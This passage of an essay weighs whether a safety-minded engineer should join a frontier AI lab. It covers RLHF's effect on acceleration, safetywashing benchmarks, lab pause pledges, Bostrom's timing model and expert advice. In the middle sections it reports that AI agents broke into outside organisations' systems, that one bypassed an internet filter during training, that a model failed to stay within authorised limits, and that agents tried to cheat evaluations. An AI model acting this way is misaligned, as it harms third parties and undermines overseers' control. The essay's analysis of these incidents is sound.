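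On the same assumption, the 20 minutes of acceleration from the pretraining job, by contrast, would cause about 3,000 deaths in expectation, or 30 if the assumption is a hundred times too pessimistic. Anyone who thinks acceleration is harmful has to take that estimate seriously, even though there is no count of victims to compare with the FBI's.

The two kinds of harm also differ in whether society can correct its mistakes afterward. After the Grok images, the company restricted the feature and the EU changed its law within a year. A bank can sometimes stop a fraudulent transfer. These corrections come too late for a family that has lost a child, and intimate pictures can circulate for decades, so society can recover from these harms more fully than the victims can. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake. This is the best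 reason to give a lot of weight to a small chance of such a disaster, but it doesn't make preventable fraud acceptable.

Safety research later in the engineer's career could in theory make up for lost preparation time, but it wouldn't help someone who had lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam. Joining a frontier lab wouldn't keep her from contributing to direct harms either. xAI, which makes Grok, is a frontier lab, and OpenAI and Meta face lawsuits with allegations similar to those against Character.AI.

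## What people who joined AI companies to reduce risk achieved

On the simplest assumptions, the pretraining job does as much good as harm if it raises the engineer's chance of later doing useful safety work by 5 to 10 percentage points. People who worry about AI have worked at frontier labs for about ten years, and some of what they did there is now public. Their public record gives some idea of how valuable such work is, though many of the accounts are their own.

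### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of a model's outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then reward the first model for outputs the second rates highly. This works for qualities such as politeness, which nobody can define well enough for a program to check.

Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017 as alignment research, and explained why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected simple versions to run into problems eventually, for instance because some bad outputs look fine to a human judge. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on people's judgments was too expensive to be practical, so they had no interest in how it might fail. He wanted to get it working so that they would become interested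 in those problems. OpenAI staff finished a first version for language models in 2019, and some of the team later adapted it for products. Christiano left in early 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano guesses that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did the most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Four days is about 300 times the 20 minutes estimated for the engineer, partly because so few people were training large language models at the time.

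He still thinks the work was worthwhile. Researchers can't easily study the harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic methods and seen how they fail. Some proposals for supervising models that are smarter than their judges, such as having two models debate in front of a person, also build directly on RLHF. As for the acceleration, he thought training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF before long.

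In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic wrote that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other capabilities-focused lab had set it up. The critic thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano apparently answered that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could use it and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

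The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. The reply estimated that this increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release might have brought it forward by one to four. The critic thought the $10 billion did three to five times as much to speed up AGI as an average $10 billion of AI investment. The estimates therefore run from a few days to about ten weeks, and the highest assumes that ChatGPT's success was entirely due to RLHF.

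The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. An observer outside Microsoft had guessed that the company trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF, but the guess is weak evidence.

How much a lost week matters depends on what drives safety work. Christiano argues that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because people were doing little to reduce AI risk then. This is right if researchers and governments mainly respond to AI progress, because an earlier ChatGPT also makes them respond earlier. If their preparation instead takes a fixed number of years, the week is lost from the end of the time available to prepare, when far more people could be using it.

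The benefits of RLHF are less certain than the acceleration. In what appears to be another of his replies under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says the most compelling argument against his impact is that most follow-up work to RLHF didn't go very well with GPT-3. If researchers needed stronger models before they could build on the method, having it early helped them less. A commenter also argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come too. The reply was that doing something sooner still matters, which is true, but this applies to the acceleration as well.

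In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano accepted that alignment helps make AI usable for everyone, including authoritarian governments that want to depend less on their people. He still judged the work worthwhile because he thinks alignment research reduces the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it speeds up AI by a year. Someone who worries more about dictators than about takeover could accept all his facts and conclude that the work isn't worthwhile.

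### Safety work that scaling would have done anyway

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and −100% means they are reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

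| Benchmark (a higher score is safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
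| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

MT-Bench measures roughly what RLHF trains models to do, and it mostly ranked the models by ability. A higher score is therefore little evidence that a lab has made its model safer. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. The last two tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it knows, and stronger models did worse on them. An engineer who makes models less sycophantic is therefore fixing something that larger models don't fix by themselves, while one who raises TruthfulQA scores may only be making an improvement slightly earlier than the next model would have brought it.

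These correlations can't show whether a particular piece of safety work speeds up AI, and a measure that is useful in one setting can be misleading in another. The Brier score, which compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answers were right, is reasonable for comparing two ways of correcting one model's overconfidence. But across different chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, because more capable models also get better scores. The correlation was 20.1% for a measure of just the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

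Later work supports the finding that more capable models aren't reliably better behaved. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models state falsehoods under pressure, and measures their factual accuracy separately. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some safety properties improve with scale, while many show flat or mixed trends.

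The scoring method can also change how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models, including on R-Judge, which measures whether a model can tell if a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but only 0.16 when the score counted only how often a model recognised safe records. Small samples can mislead too. Across seven models, scores for recognising safe records and for refusing harmful tasks seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, which is not many more, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

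Targeted work might fix these problems even if scaling doesn't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that fine-tuning for safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than their general progress would predict. The value of a safety career also depends on how much of this work will still need people.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour. A monitor rejected methods that copied a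 stronger model's behaviour or used the benchmark's own data. The evaluation also disqualified any method that clearly lowered a model's scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception they closed 85%, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. A monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

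Most of the capability scores did not fall much, so some alignment work may have little direct effect on general ability. But the evaluation measured only losses in capability, so it couldn't show whether a more honest model also sells better. If RLHF sped up AI, it was most likely by making models sell better.

If the engineer moves to safety research in three years, agents may already do much of the work that has good benchmarks. People will probably contribute more where failures are hard to measure, and some of those failures are important. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.

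### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders sought influence by leaving OpenAI and starting a lab they controlled. They had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until after ChatGPT came out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, writes about this period in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks the company's early reluctance to push the frontier was genuine because it made sacrifices to avoid doing so, but the reluctance didn't last. Some early investors seem to have taken it as a firm commitment.

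In 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which listed dangerous capabilities to test for and the protections a model with those capabilities would need. It committed the company to pause if the protections weren't ready. 80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within a year. But Anthropic's staff can't take all the credit. Christiano told Patel that he had been pushing labs to adopt such policies, and by then he was running an independent research organisation.

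Because of the policy, for example, Anthropic added extra protections against theft of the model and against its use in making biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks, so Anthropic will rarely be far enough ahead for a pause to be likely. Competition seems to be the main cause of the change. People who had joined Anthropic because of the pledge couldn't make the company keep it. Three months before the change, Carlsmith wrote that companies' freedom to revise such policies shows the limits of relying on them. He was also wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost.

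Anthropic did stop some work later that year without the pledge. In August it said it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The pause followed the break-ins, which probably did more to cause it than any written policy did.

### Departures and pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned a month earlier, later estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left.

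These resignations didn't visibly slow OpenAI, which released its first reasoning model that September, but they did help to change its exit terms. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he risked losing shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal gave journalists a story, and OpenAI dropped the practice after they exposed it, probably because of the public embarrassment.

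In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not deal with it privately.

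A second pause came in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, incidents triggered the pause. Staff contributed by detecting and investigating what the agents had done, but there is no public evidence that they could have secured a pause without an incident.

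In-house testers deserve more credit for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The public had never used it, so the decision can't have been a response to users' complaints. But a US senator had recently opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which made another failure much more damaging for OpenAI, and the same test results might not have stopped a release in 2024.

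The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two leading models by late November. Even so, if the tests held back the frontier by a week, they cancelled out three years of pretraining work by about 500 average researchers. If 50 people at OpenAI share the credit, each offset the work of ten researchers over those three years. But the tests may not have delayed the frontier at all if OpenAI kept using the model for its own research.

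### Learning at a lab and leaving later

The engineer's plan is to learn on a pretraining team for three years and then move to safety. Frontier labs don't publish how many of their capabilities staff make this move, and there don't seem to be good outside figures. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, but engineers can change labs and keep doing the same kind of work. Christiano, Leike and Kokotajlo are also poor evidence for the plan, because they were already working on AI risk before they left OpenAI.

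Pay can make it hard to leave. Suppose the lab grants the engineer $2 million in shares, a quarter of which vest each year. If the price has tripled when she leaves after three years, she gives up $1.5 million. If the lab has granted her more shares since, she also gives up any of those that haven't vested. 80,000 Hours says this leads some people to stay longer than they think they should. Anthropic's stock-market listing will make it easier for staff to sell shares they already own, but not the ones they would lose by leaving. But staying would also let her donate more, and $1.5 million could fund an average safety researcher for several years.

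Exit terms can limit what departing employees do with their knowledge. OpenAI's old agreements stopped former staff from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic used secret non-disparagement agreements too, though Carlsmith says it has discontinued them and no longer enforces the old ones. These agreements make the record of what insiders achieved harder to trust, because people who thought they had achieved nothing at a lab had a reason to keep quiet. Even without such terms, a government or an independent testing organisation may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a lab.

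Her views may also drift. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously, but a small change could be enough to keep her there for six years instead of three. Her colleagues might also change her mind with good arguments, and she would find it hard to tell afterwards whether the arguments or social pressure had persuaded her. It would help if, before starting, she wrote down what would make her leave and showed the list to a friend outside the industry.

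### Carlsmith's reasons for joining and the case for staying away

Carlsmith studied AI risk for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, then went to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He shares this view of the danger with Joe Rogero, who tells engineers to stay out of frontier labs. He also shares many of the worries of Remmelt, a forum writer who has pressed 80,000 Hours to stop listing many of the labs' jobs.

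Writers disagree about whether a lab like Anthropic can do more good than harm. Rogero argues that every frontier lab mainly produces research that makes AI more powerful, and that none is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. Remmelt adds that OpenAI's rapid scaling led Google and others to compete, and that Anthropic seemed to be following the same path. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world because it can study frontier models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and the removal of the pause pledge has since weakened his case. He also thinks some people do good work at harmful organisations, so he wouldn't refuse a job only because the company as a whole does harm.

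Rogero doubts that safety work inside a lab is an exception. He argues that most of it enables or excuses further scaling, citing RLHF and research on supervising stronger models. The *Safetywashing* correlations support him on both, but not on sycophancy. Carlsmith defends the work by arguing that even a pause in AI development would mostly provide time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to use that time. Remmelt fears that safety staff play an almost ceremonial role because they can't keep up with the scaling. A commenter replied that capabilities researchers might take the risks more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried.

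Rogero thinks nobody who joins now will be able to slow a lab from inside. Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior people, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, with no obvious moment to use it. Remmelt would rather staff reported present malpractice than waited for proof of an extinction risk. Carlsmith thinks insiders can help restrain AI development by testing for danger and making the evidence credible. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this view, since the testers found a problem that their employer was willing to act on. But a model that exceeds its instructions also threatens a company's sales and reputation, and a profitable model that seems to behave well would be much harder to stop.

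Carlsmith also tried to protect his independence. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and he intends to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was taking shares at all, since someone in his role shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if he concludes that a model is unsafe. This objection seems right, because being able to afford a loss doesn't remove the temptation to avoid it. Carlsmith admits that some risk of distorted incentives remains.

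Respected people who join a lab also lend it their reputation. Remmelt argues that labs use alignment work to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. When he complained about 80,000 Hours' job listings, the organization removed one but changed little else. Carlsmith published his essay partly so that people wouldn't mistake his decision to join a lab for a full endorsement of it, though far more people will hear where he works than will read the essay. He accepts that having so many safety-minded people at one company is a problem, and that he is adding to it.

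Rogero's last objection, the most relevant to the engineer, is that anyone a frontier lab would hire for machine-learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere, and that labs offer little direct mentoring. 80,000 Hours disagrees about the training and considers these companies among the best places to learn. Both could be right, depending on how experienced the applicant is. Carlsmith's essay doesn't help the engineer decide whether to take the pretraining job, because he was choosing a role that he thought mattered for safety and suited him unusually well. Following his example would mean asking the lab whether it has an opening on a safety team.

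## Whether faster progress is worse: arguments, surveys and career advice

Carlsmith and Rogero both fear the technology, and in most of the calculations so far, every minute of acceleration counts as a harm. Other people think acceleration is harmless or even good. If it is good, the 20 minutes the engineer would add on the pretraining team count in favour of that job.

### Research and laws that take time

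In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI asked everyone who was deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities to stop. He expects that if people build AGI before they understand how it works, it will kill everyone. He thinks humanity has to build AGI eventually, so he wasn't asking them to stop forever. He also exempted alignment researchers whose work speeds up AI as an unwelcome side effect.

This view assumes that extra staff can't speed up work on some problems, such as the 20-year problem described by one of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted. The same expert thinks that people can't coordinate well enough to control who launches AGI first, and that if several teams get close, the one that most overestimates its own safety will go ahead, however careful the others are.

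A commenter asked Soares why his request would have any effect, given that China exists. This is a good objection to the hope that refusals alone could delay AGI by decades, because other developers would carry on. But a small delay doesn't require everyone to cooperate. By the middle labour estimate, an average researcher who turns down a frontier job delays frontier AI by about seven minutes for each year they would have worked there.

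Governments need time too, and some lawmakers doubt that they can act fast enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI ask the labs to slow down together until safety research catches up. They think such coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They consider their own laws the strongest state laws in the country, but they still don't think legislation is enough.

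### Unused compute and careful labs

One argument for faster progress is that delay could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose researchers stop improving algorithms for five years while the world's computing power doubles every year. When they start again, they can use 32 times as much compute at once, and AI might improve as much in months as it otherwise would have in several years. 80,000 Hours calls this a hardware overhang. Safety researchers would then have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still too weak to do much harm.

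The main reply is that nobody knows which ingredient of AGI will arrive last. If the last ingredient is an idea rather than chips, a large overhang may already exist, and a delay now would add little to the danger. Labs in 2026 want more chips than they can get, so much of the world's AI compute can't be idle, but labs could quickly switch the chips that serve customers to running a much better model.

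The overhang argument supports work on improving algorithms now, but not work on designing chips, because more chips make the overhang larger. OpenAI has argued that building and releasing AI quickly gives society time to adapt. 80,000 Hours replies that Sam Altman's large ventures in compute cast doubt on his sincerity, though not on the argument.

Another argument is that a careful lab may need to lead. According to 80,000 Hours, an unusually responsible company that moves faster could keep less cautious projects out of the field, and it would need frontier models so it could test for danger and warn others credibly. But one of its anonymous experts calls people who act on this view "extremely irresponsible". The lab also has to stay ahead long enough to use its lead, and the median lead lasts about seven weeks. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge makes it harder to say which lab would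 qualify as careful. The argument is therefore a better reason to choose a careful lab over a reckless one than to join a lab at all.

### Bostrom's case that delay costs lives

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risk of human extinction, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long delays in building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) usually do people alive today more harm than good. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

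He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody. Launching raises life expectancy if

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

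His next model lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Let p be the risk if people launch today, and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). The best number of years to wait is

> t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to some illustrative cases.

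| Risk if launched today | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | a tenth | none |
| 20% | a hundredth | none |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years |
| 20% | nine-tenths | 1.3 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years |

If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of 1 in 40 means that 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year of waiting. The actual number is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is lower because most people alive today have decades left to live. At the lower death rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

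The earlier illustration assumed that each extra year of preparation reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is only slightly more than this. At that rate, the engineer's 20-minute speedup would cause about 3,000 deaths in expectation. But about two people die every second, so if superintelligence ended nearly all deaths, the speedup would also prevent up to 2,400. Acceleration would be clearly harmful if a year of preparation reduced the risk by two points, but beneficial if it reduced the risk by only half a point.

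People who reject catastrophic risk altogether, as Yann LeCun does, would put the value of preparation near zero, so in these calculations faster progress would only bring the medical benefits forward. But they would need to be very confident to rule out delay. If a sceptic gives a 10% chance to the view that a year of preparation reduces the risk by ten percentage points, the expected reduction is still one point, which is enough to favour delay.

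Bostrom also distinguishes the phase before AGI exists from the phase after. He expects safety research to speed up greatly for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as he puts it. On this view, the pretraining job might do good in 2027 but do harm once AGI exists.

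But people would have to be able to pause at the right time. A leading lab could use its lead to take extra precautions, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, but notes that today's leads last only a few months. He also says a government pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes, or by starting too early and making people unwilling to pause again. If nobody can arrange a pause, reaching AGI sooner would reduce preparation time without providing the period of fast safety research.

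The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he adds that he might never do an analysis that includes them. If humanity could survive for millions of years, a year's delay matters very little compared with even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. So anyone who gives future people much weight should prefer much longer waits than those in the table.

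Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. But Bostrom points out that the old and the seriously ill have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for a safe one.

### Eleven replies to one question

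80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven answered, all anonymously. One answer was written as if OpenAI had not yet finished GPT-4, so at least some of them probably predate its release in March 2023. The table groups the answers by the premise that most influences their advice.

| Deciding premise | Replies | Advice |
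|---|---|---|
| Lost time is very costly | 4 | Avoid capabilities work, with few exceptions |
| One person speeds up AI little but can gain or influence a lot | 3 | Be open to such jobs |
| The effect depends on what the work improves | 2 | Judge the project rather than its label |
| Leading labs need to trust each other | 1 | Join a major lab if you can increase that trust |
| The considerations roughly balance | 1 | Take a junior job to learn, with precautions, or a very senior one to push for safety |

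None of the eleven experts argues that faster progress is simply better. One who recommends being open to capabilities jobs still thinks acceleration is bad, all else equal, but considers one engineer's contribution small. That expert would spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well and the rest questioning the company's decisions. Another expert, who opposes such jobs, believes that top researchers account for much of the field's progress, and that one who chooses safety over capabilities helps both by slowing AI and by speeding up alignment research. Both experts can be right, since the first is describing an ordinary engineer and the second an exceptional one.

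The most detailed reply proposes a test based on whether the work removes a bottleneck to AGI. It asks six questions:

- Does the work directly bring AGI closer? The clearest cases make it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, through better architectures, optimisers, low-precision training or chips.
- Will it encourage other people to do similar work or pay for larger training runs? It might also encourage some of them to work on alignment.
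- Will it make progress around the time of AGI more gradual or more abrupt? Higher spending now leaves less room for a sudden increase later.
- Does it make models more useful without making them more dangerous? The expert thinks that aligning a language model does, because it adds little to what the model understands about the world.
- Does it make new alignment research possible, such as experiments in which models debate each other or help researchers?
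- Who will use the work, and will they publish it? Secrecy can prevent much of the harm, but secrets leak, and alignment researchers also lose the benefit.

The expert would avoid work on a bottleneck unless it clearly helps alignment or has careful safeguards, even if it would be good for the person's career. This rules out the engineer's pretraining offer. Another of the eleven would tell a junior person to "probably go for it" because of the skills she would gain. The two disagree mainly about how useful those skills will be later. Under the test, the chatbot and voice offers need much less scrutiny, and students don't need to worry. But the fourth question is out of date, because reinforcement learning can now make a finished model much more capable as well as better behaved.

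A different expert cares most about whether the work stays secret, and summarises the view as "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." This expert sees no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, and so considers it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, release models or code, or draw attention to the techniques behind a secret advance. The expert also thinks it is wrong to show off exciting results or make AI companies look so profitable that more people start them. FlashAttention and Muon both spread quickly after their inventors released them, which supports the concern about publishing.

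However, secrecy can't make frontier research harmless. The leading labs keep many of their methods private and still overtake each other every few weeks. Secrecy can also keep governments from learning about dangers. A lab could reduce both problems by publishing its safety test results while keeping its training methods private.

The expert who puts trust first thinks the biggest factor people can influence is whether the first two to five labs to build transformative AI deal honestly with each other and the public. If they do, they could agree on rules that stop many smaller labs from doing something reckless. The expert suggests that lowering by 1% Lab A's estimate of the chance that Lab B will betray it, without deceiving anyone, is enough to justify working on capabilities at a major lab. A tenth of that reduction might be too little, and ten times as much is more than enough.

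Nobody can measure such a change, and an engineer who debugs training runs rarely deals with a rival lab. The expert partly accepts this, and advises people who can't judge their effect on trust to stay out of capabilities research. Someone at a major lab who finds a way to build AGI six months sooner should probably keep it secret. Work at a small lab is probably fine if it doesn't advance the state of the art or undermine the larger labs' precautions. SpaceX's dispute with OpenAI over Cursor shows how little some of the leading companies trust each other.

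80,000 Hours thinks these replies probably represent the range of views, but they can't be used to estimate how common each view is. It chose people it considered well informed and already knew to disagree with one another, and half of those it asked didn't reply. Even if the eleven who replied were a random sample, four replies out of eleven would be consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 69% of experts sharing that view.

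### The staff letter and its critics

A much larger survey gives a better idea of what researchers wanted in 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, asked people who had published at leading AI conferences what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Most respondents weren't building frontier models, and they answered before AI agents wrote much of the labs' code or broke into other companies' systems.

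In July 2026 employees of frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

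The letter has 1,324 signatories, but it "doesn't call for a stop or a pause", as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so signing it doesn't imply support for slower AI. The signatories' comments, which Mowshowitz collects in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the labs must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but wants a plan in case it is. Another colleague, Geoff Penington, used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wishes it were harder.

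The signatories also don't represent all lab staff. On the evening the letter came out, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to figures Mowshowitz reproduces. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. The 96% of lab staff who hadn't signed may have disagreed, feared trouble at work, or not seen the letter. Some signatories were also cautious, since 267 of the first 1,134 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026).

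Many people had reasons to sign besides fear of AI. Signing has no immediate downside for a company, and a future limit would also hold back its rivals. OpenAI had just had to explain why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Altman said the company had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's staff could sign without annoying their chief executive, since he had signed too. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, because many employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

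Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted labs to let independent evaluators work inside them, companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Earlier in the year, Häggström had criticised Amodei for insisting that AI companies had to keep pushing forward.

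Critics attacked the letter from both sides. Soares thought it was too soft, according to Mowshowitz, and compared its opening to engineers praising a bridge's benefits when experts disagree only about how likely it is to collapse. Other opponents warned of international tyranny or dismissed the letter as a way to protect profits. After Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. A much broader group wants a moratorium on superintelligence, which goes further than the letter. Over 50,000 people had signed a 2025 letter calling for one, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

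If governments did limit the pace of AI development, an engineer would no longer speed up frontier AI by joining a lab that could reach the limit without her. Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then pause would also become more realistic. But the letter says the world doesn't yet have the tools to limit the pace, so for now neither argument can justify taking the pretraining job.

### Advice for different roles

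People who give career advice disagree more about AI policy than about particular jobs. The table compares the review by 80,000 Hours, Soares's 2023 request and the replies to it, and Rogero's advice to refuse any job at a frontier lab.

| Role | 80,000 Hours | Soares and replies to him | Rogero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or improving frontier models | Avoid unless you have great trust in the company | Stop | Refuse |
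| Sales, fundraising, communications or operations at a frontier lab | Avoid on the same condition | Avoid supporting roles such as front-end or infrastructure work | Refuse |
| Safety, security or risk policy at a frontier lab | Often among the best options | Exempts alignment research with side effects | Refuse |
| Products built on existing models | Reasonable if they don't advance transformative AI | Recommended by one reply | Not ruled out, but not his priority |
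| Safety or policy work outside the labs | Recommended | Soares suggests studying how today's models work | Recommended |

All three advise against most jobs that make frontier models more capable, encourage safety work outside the labs, and mostly accept work on applications. One reply to a job-seeker under Soares's request was "work on applications of existing AI, not the frontier". But that doesn't settle whether to build infrastructure at a strong company just behind the leaders, which the job-seeker had also asked about, and it doesn't address start-ups that build training environments for frontier labs.

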